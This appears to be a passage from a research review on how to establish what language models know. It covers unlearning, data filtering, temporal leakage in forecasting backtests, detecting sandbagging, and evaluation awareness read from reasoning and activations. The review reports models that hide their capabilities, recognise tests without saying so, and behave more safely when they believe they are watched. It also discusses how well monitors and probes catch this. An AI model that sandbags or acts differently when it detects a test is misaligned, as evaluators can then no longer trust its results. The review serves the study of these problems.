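| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Trained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| After NPO, an established unlearning method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| After the best version of RULE, a new method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

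A model that never had the facts reaches 62.2%, so only the 12.3-percentage-point difference between that and NPO's 74.5% suggests that information survived.

Reisizadeh and colleagues present the last row as near-complete success, which it is for a developer who wants the model to stop giving these answers. But it is odd evidence of ignorance, because an ignorant model sometimes guesses right. Their method repeatedly samples answers, picks out the correct ones and trains the model against them. The model may have learned which answers to avoid, in which case its weights still depend on the facts and do not meet Deeb and Roger's definition. Or it may just rarely give a definite answer to such questions.

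Work on image classifiers also suggests that a model's outputs are a poor guide to whether information has been removed. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 major unlearning methods and, for most of them, could restore much of the "forgotten" information from the internal representations that remained. Retraining from a pretrained model didn't solve the problem, because the pretrained model already contained useful features.

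Unlearning in an agent has to cover more than the model's weights. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an agent's memory can contain recoverable material derived from a deleted item. If the company deleted the purchasing agent's note about the recall, a later summary based on that note might still mention the recall.

### Leaving information out of the training data

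A developer has a stronger case that a model does not know something if the model never received the information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about a sensitive area of biology.

Their filter first searched documents for terms from a list. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final training phase and put back the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

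On the standard multiple-choice test for this subject, always picking the longest option gives the right answer 46% of the time. To limit this kind of guessing, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

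The filtered models also stayed weak in the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Existing safeguards that developers add after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. This is good evidence that the filtered models weren't just suppressing the information, since suppressed information tends to return quickly. They seem to have had to learn the subject from scratch.

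The filtered models could still use the information when it was in their context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. They did much worse with an additional safeguard that disrupts a model's activations on such text. So the filtered models' weights probably didn't contain the information, but an agent built on one of them could still read it with a search tool and use it. For the same reason, examining only the model can't show that a company's purchasing agent was unaware of the recall.

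Filtering also requires knowing what to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. Even searching the training data for a fact can't show that a model doesn't know it, since the model may infer it from several other facts.

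### Events after the training cutoff

A model's weights can't contain a report of an event that happened after the developer last changed them, so the purchasing agent's weights can't contain the recall notice, which came later. This is the safest way to show that information is absent from the weights, because it doesn't depend on any test of the model.

Developers also publish a knowledge cutoff, which is earlier than the release date and less reliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that this date is meant to warn users about outdated answers, and that it may not account for data the developer collected after the main training phase. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. It replied that it had no record of a meeting. When the instructions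 stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It might have guessed this date, because the press had already discussed a November visit in October.

Cutoffs matter most in backtesting, where researchers ask a model to forecast events that have already happened so that they don't have to wait for the results. If the weights contain an outcome, the model may be recalling it rather than forecasting it. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a model is asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the model knows it is taking a backtest, it can infer that she died before then, because the question already has an answer.

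The usual check for leaked outcomes compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check doesn't work. A model's score before the cutoff reflects its forecasting skill, its legitimate knowledge of recent circumstances, and any leaked outcomes. That knowledge becomes less useful as events move further past the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models couldn't have memorised. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier events, a difference that anyone using the check would have taken for leakage.

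They also prove that scores alone aren't enough to determine how much leakage there was. Suppose a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, where 0 is perfect. Without leakage, its score could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow this range.

A partial memory can distort the result considerably. In Zhang and Stadie's simplest model, leakage moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest forecast to the real outcome. If the honest forecast has a Brier score of $b_0$, leakage reduces it by

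$$b_0\,w(2-w)$$

For example, if a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, without remembering the outcome, its score would be $0.6^2 = 0.36$. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 70%, which cuts the score by three quarters, to $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

Measuring leakage requires a baseline. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a second one that couldn't have seen the outcomes and whose knowledge ages similarly. If the tested model's score is 0.06 better before the cutoff than after it, and the second model's is 0.05 better over the same dates, the estimated leakage is 0.01.

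Zhang and Stadie checked these methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on matching documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The copies did about equally well on questions without planted documents. With 64 documents per question, the leaky copy's Brier score was 0.063 better. The jump at the pretend cutoff was 0.052 for the leaky copy and 0.012 for the other.

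They then compared four leading models with models that had later cutoffs and found no significant jump at any of the four cutoffs. But a second test of one of the four, GPT-5.5, found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. This test compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made before the events happened. The first comparison could easily have missed leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, so it didn't show that the models were free of leakage.

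If a forecasting agent can search the web, later information can also reach its context. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google searches set to return only pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One page with later information was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and listed launches up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

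On 93 questions for which a page gave away the answer, a model had a Brier score of 0.108 when it received pages that contained important later information. When it received only pages without such information, its score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a saved copy of the web from the right date.

The model may not need to lack the later information if it doesn't use it. *TEMPO* (2026) trains models to base each forecast only on evidence from before the relevant date. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), just asking a model to do this is unreliable, because models can't dependably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. The paper's method uses separate software to check the model's claims one by one.

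### Models that hide what they can do

A failed test is no evidence of inability if the model was sandbagging. To study sandbagging, researchers build password-locked models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password, and a weak model's answers when the password is missing or wrong. The experimenters can use the password to prove that the model has the ability, then check whether an evaluator without the password finds it.

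*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging without knowing how they had been made. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises with tools. Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest, but the red team gave Baobab a distracting habit of overusing double negatives and Maple one of switching languages while reasoning.

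In the first phase, the blue team could question the models and examine their activations. It classified only Oak correctly, flagged all three honest models, and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for release. In the second phase it could also train the models. It then caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but became less sure about Oak, so it got two out of five right. The methods had different strengths:

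| Method | Evidence against the sandbaggers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | None against Cedar, some against Oak | Frequent, even for Yew, a copy of a model the team trusted |
| Prompts meant to improve performance | Little against Cedar, 8 points of improvement for Oak | Honest models often improved as much |
| Deception probes | Clear against Cedar, none against Oak | Baobab's double negatives set them off |
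| Training on one correct example | Large improvements for both, though the team tested Oak's hacking only after the game | Baobab improved by 10 points on science questions |

Cedar's transcripts looked innocent because the red team had trained it to match a real weaker model's word probabilities, so it made the mistakes that model would make. The probes did better than the blue team realised, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

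Training on a single correct example was the most effective method, but it can also improve an honest model and exaggerate how much a sandbagger was hiding. Oak's score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 percentage points with this training, but by only 13 with the password. After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the models' weights. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't, so the method couldn't reliably separate the two.

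Other researchers look for suspicious patterns in the answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests whether a model's pattern of results looks unusual compared with that of 171 genuine models. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the genuine models, the test caught 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on targeted items, but only 11 of 31 in which it underperformed uniformly.

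A very low score on a multiple-choice test can reveal hidden knowledge. Clinical psychologists use this to detect patients who fake memory loss, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains. On 100 questions with four options, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right, and has only about a one-in-7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer. A person who scores that low must recognise many of the correct answers in order to avoid them. However, small language models told to underperform in that study favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test didn't catch them. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats this preference for certain positions as a warning sign, but acknowledges that a more capable model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

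Asking a model directly can miss a secret, because secret-keeping models deny having one. It also causes false alarms, because ordinary models sometimes confess to sandbagging that nobody trained into them. Cooney and colleagues asked two ordinary Llama models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The larger model falsely confessed on three questions and the smaller one on six.

An evaluator who only needs to know the most a model can do doesn't have to decide whether it was sandbagging. She can train it on correct examples and measure the result, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. It does no harm if honest models also improve, because she wants to know what they can do too. But she needs examples from the same kind of task, since training Oak on other tasks didn't restore its hacking ability. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for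 reasons of its own, which might perform well during training and underperform elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, she may have no correct examples to train on.

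## Comparing the methods: does a model know that it is being tested?

Researchers have tried most of these methods on the same claim, that a model knows it is being tested. They call this knowledge "evaluation awareness". It matters because test results predict a model's behavior in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings.

Suppose an evaluator gives the purchasing agent made-up orders for recalled valves and counts how often it warns the buyer. The agent recognises the test in 40% of these orders and never mistakes a real order for a test. If it warns the buyer 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 60% of the time otherwise, the evaluator will measure a warning rate of 74%, but real buyers will get only 60%. If nothing else differs between the settings, the error is

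$$\text{measured rate} - \text{real rate} = (a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{use}}) \times d$$

Here $a_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test orders in which the agent believes it is being tested, $a_{\text{use}}$ is the same share for real orders, and $d$ is how much that belief changes the warning rate. In the example, the error is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. The evaluator needs to know both how often the agent recognises a test and how much this changes the warning rate.

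Logs and memory files are less useful here than they were for the recall notice. Usually no message announces the test, so logs have no retrieval to record. The agent infers that it is being tested from cues such as an implausible company or an exam-like question. Evidence of that inference has to come from what the agent writes, what it does, or its activations.

### Mentioning a test and recognising one when asked

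The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also gives the Institute's results on evaluation awareness:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an evaluation without a prompt to do so | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
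| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the evaluation out of two conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

The fall in mentions from 11.0% to 2.3% could mean that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often, which would make its results more trustworthy. It could also mean that the model recognised them at least as often but mentioned it less, in which case a monitor that reads its reasoning would miss the problem. Its answers when asked support the second explanation. But they don't show whether it had recognised the tests while taking them, because the question may have led it to notice cues it had overlooked.

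The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably also exaggerates how much better Opus 4.6 is at recognising tests. A model that labels more conversations as evaluations will correctly label more of the actual evaluations, even if it is no better at distinguishing them from real conversations. The Institute's summary doesn't report how often the models mistook real conversations for evaluations. Comparing two conversations avoids this problem, because one is always an evaluation and guessing is right half the time. On that test, Opus 4.6 was only eight percentage points better than Opus 4.5. It may therefore be slightly better at recognising tests and much more willing to call something a test.

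How often a model mentions being tested also depends on the test. Apollo Research examined early versions of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found that they often said they were being tested. It concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no mentions from most open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm. Mentions also aren't steadily disappearing from newer models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported significantly more of them than in earlier models.

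Even a full record of a model's reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about its situation that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on a broader behaviour called verbalized metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning covers how someone will grade or reward it.

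A model can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (notes that state what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The main model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. The behaviour was artificial, but the result shows that removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily stop the model from recognising the test.

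### Reading awareness from activations

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. This suggests that the model encodes the difference. But test and real prompts also differ in style, so a probe might detect artificial wording even if the model hadn't concluded that it was being tested.

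Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions, to look for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from Opus's replies in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated a description of each. A language model then graded the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions indicated that Opus thought it was in an evaluation.

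In one test, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. In one transcript, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer, and did not mention suspecting a test in its reasoning. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The grader had to distinguish such descriptions from ones that were only about exam-like text. For example, it counted "this is a safety evaluation context" but not a remark about the format of an Indian chemistry exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

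Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

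An agreement rate of 97% does not show that false alarms are rare, because a single description is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The low rate on real conversations is better evidence that false alarms are rare. They might still be more common on tests, which contain more exam-like text that the grader could misjudge.

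The percentages also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If signs of awareness were scattered at random, a rate of 16% with 50 tokens would rise to 29% with 100. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the method detected awareness of the test less often than the model mentioned it. The mention took up a small part of a long reply, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss it. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the mention didn't refer to a test.

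Such misses appear common in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that activations alone indicated awareness in 6.5% of turns, words alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear. The model therefore mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and its activations clearly showed awareness in only about a quarter of those. If silent awareness is equally hard to detect, reading activations misses most of it.

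Two similar methods also gave very different results for the blackmail test. Before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their study, Anthropic had analysed Opus 4.6 on the same test with an activation oracle that wrote free-form descriptions. That analysis also sampled 50 tokens, and it counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned an evaluation. It found awareness in a very high share of transcripts, including many where the model hadn't mentioned a test. The two analyses used different graders, so the disagreement may come partly from what each grader counted as awareness.

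### Changing a belief that nobody can observe

Nobody can check these readings against what the model really believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was in a test, and checked whether the readings changed accordingly:

- **Tests and real use.** The readings showed awareness more often on most evaluations than in ordinary conversations.
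- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction for being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it to the model's activations raised the rate of awareness and subtracting it lowered the rate. This also happened on knowledge tests where the model never mentioned a test.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

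These results are good evidence that the readings aren't arbitrary, but they could have other explanations. The autoencoder may have recognised a benchmark that the original model hadn't identified, and some descriptions named SWE-bench. In that case, making a prompt less exam-like would lower the readings whatever the original model believed. Steering, like the injected concepts in Lindsey's experiments, adds a strong, artificial signal, so success with it may not carry over to natural conditions.

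The realism edits may also have addressed only some of the causes of evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. Removing instructions that asked a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

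To measure how often a reader is right, researchers need to know for each prompt whether the model recognised a test. They can't tell this from the prompt's source, because chatbot users sometimes run tests and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Asking the model in a separate conversation doesn't show what it recognised in the original one.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to supply this label itself. They started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and did the following:

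1. They trained it on 164,470 generated documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned to add the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test.
2. They collected replies to test questions in which the model had used the sign, and replies to real user messages in which it hadn't. Another language model removed the reasoning about tests and the sign from these replies.
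3. They trained the model to imitate the edited replies, then trained it further to prefer them to versions with the original reasoning or with the wrong use of the sign.

The finished model mentioned tests in its reasoning much less often than the original model did, but how often it added the sign varied widely between sets of prompts. In most experiments, its instructions also said that it was an X100 model. The table compares how often it added the sign with how often the original model's reasoning called a question test-like or suspected that the user was testing it:

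| Prompts | Original model: test-like question | Original model: user is testing it | Sign | Sign when told it was a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment, workplace scenarios including blackmail | 4.5% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat, real user messages | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

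Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three kinds of reader could predict the sign from activations that came before it. They tried ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the test-related words that the Jacobian lens lists, and activation oracles asked whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. They built all of these on the original model, so none of them could have learned what the sign meant. The readers worked best at a position just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUC there for the version of each reader with the highest median:

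| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with adjustable cues | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, requests with placeholders that hint at a test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these modest medians are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of many versions and positions. On the reasoning problems, the prompt's first word, always "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a reader could do well on them without detecting any awareness. The oracle's training also seems to have added little, since the original model reached a median of 0.580 without it when the researchers again chose the best of 18 versions of the question.

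Four of the probes used directions derived from pairs of prompts, one describing a test and one not, and their median AUCs were close to chance, between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these directions had a median AUC of only 0.485 as a probe, yet adding it to the activations raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the model towards deployment lowered the rate to 0.2%. A direction can therefore change how a model responds to tests even if a probe using it can't detect whether the model recognised one, so the steering results for the autoencoder should be given less weight.

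### Does the sign measure awareness?

The sign does seem to depend on the idea of an evaluation and not just on the format of a question. When the instructions said that the interaction wasn't an evaluation, the sign's rate on the same MMLU questions fell from 99.7% to 0.1%. The rate was below 1% on all 14 prompt sets for which Donnelly and colleagues report this comparison.

However, the sign tracks only one kind of awareness. Across 3,176 prompts, it tended to appear where the original model had called the question test-like (Kendall's tau of 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1), but it had almost no correlation with suspicions about the user's intent (−0.09). Safety evaluators are usually more concerned about those suspicions, because a model that thinks someone is checking whether it will misbehave has a reason to behave well, while a model that merely notices a multiple-choice format may not.

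The sign also works poorly on agent tasks, which look very different from the prompts used in training. In the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, it almost never appeared, even when the model was told in its instructions that it was being tested. Its absence there is weak evidence that the model was unaware, because the model may have recognised the test but failed to apply the rule. An investigator couldn't use this sign to check whether a purchasing agent had recognised a simulated order.

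Finally, the sign is itself an output, produced after a particular kind of training, so researchers still have to assume that the model used it whenever it recognised a test. The model had also learned to express its recognition, which should make that recognition easier to find than if the model had never expressed it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore regard this as an easy case in several respects, but the readers were still unreliable.

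But the poor scores don't prove that the readers missed awareness that was there. The model might not recognise a test until partway through its reasoning, after the position where the readers worked best. Scores from later positions were mostly no better, but those scores have problems of their own. The extra training may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would make readers built on the original model less accurate.

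### Individual cases and averages

The results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more encouraging than those of Donnelly and colleagues, but the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Donnelly and colleagues studied a smaller model and didn't test autoencoders. They also asked whether a reader could identify the particular prompts a model recognised, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly compared average rates.

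A reader that is unreliable on individual prompts can still be useful for comparing averages across sets of prompts. Suppose it flags 30% of the prompts that a model recognises as tests and 20% of those it doesn't. A flag on one prompt is then only weak evidence that the model recognises it as a test. But over thousands of prompts, the reader would flag a larger share of a set that the model usually recognises as tests than of a set that it rarely does.

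This works only if the reader makes the same kinds of error on both sets. If exam-like wording causes false alarms, a set with more such wording will get a higher rate even if the model recognises both sets equally often. In the reasoning problems from Donnelly and colleagues' study, one feature of the wording closely followed the label. Autoencoders are therefore best used to compare versions of a test that differ as little as possible. Neither study justifies a confident claim that a model silently recognised a test in a particular run.

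### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts from an automated safety audit of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the activation readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

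That is a claim that the model *used* its awareness, but it depends on how a judge interprets the readings. It also doesn't establish whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

Two 2026 studies, both cited by Donnelly and colleagues, reached conflicting conclusions about whether a model's stated awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom, writing for the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that stated awareness inflates measured safety. They found that it was often associated with safer behaviour across models. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff instead added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models, and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

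Both findings could be right. An obviously dangerous request may make a model suspicious and also make it refuse, so awareness and safe behaviour could occur together even if neither caused the other. Editing the reasoning avoids that problem, but it tests only the effect of the words. A model can still act on its recognition of a test after the words are gone, as Montoya and colleagues' coding models did. The effect may also depend on the model and the behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which editing such reasoning did change how often models took covert actions.

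Steering a model's activations tests more than what the model writes, and its effects have also been mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered open models towards and away from awareness of being tested in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. The effects on safety differed in size and direction between models.

Anthropic suppressed four directions related to testing in Opus 4.6. Suppressing one of them reduced mentions of tests and moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. Suppressing the other three, or random directions, had much smaller effects. This suggests that the original tests may have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic also offers a less worrying explanation, which is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. The model would then be equally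 suspicious of real people who tried to misuse it.

On tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero even when steering greatly reduced mentions of a test. On the blackmail test, the activation oracle still detected awareness in a fairly large share of transcripts after steering. The model may have continued to behave well because it still recognised the test, so the low rate of misbehaviour doesn't show that awareness had no effect.

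The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This sentence lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and a single environment.

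For Fable 5.2, this gives a rough estimate of 27 percentage points for $d$, the difference that awareness makes. The true difference could be larger, because the model may have recognised the test in some of the runs without the added sentence. It could also be smaller, because the model may have treated a sentence about measuring its behaviour as a hint to behave well. The experiment also doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 recognises a test by itself, which the evaluator would need to know to correct her results.
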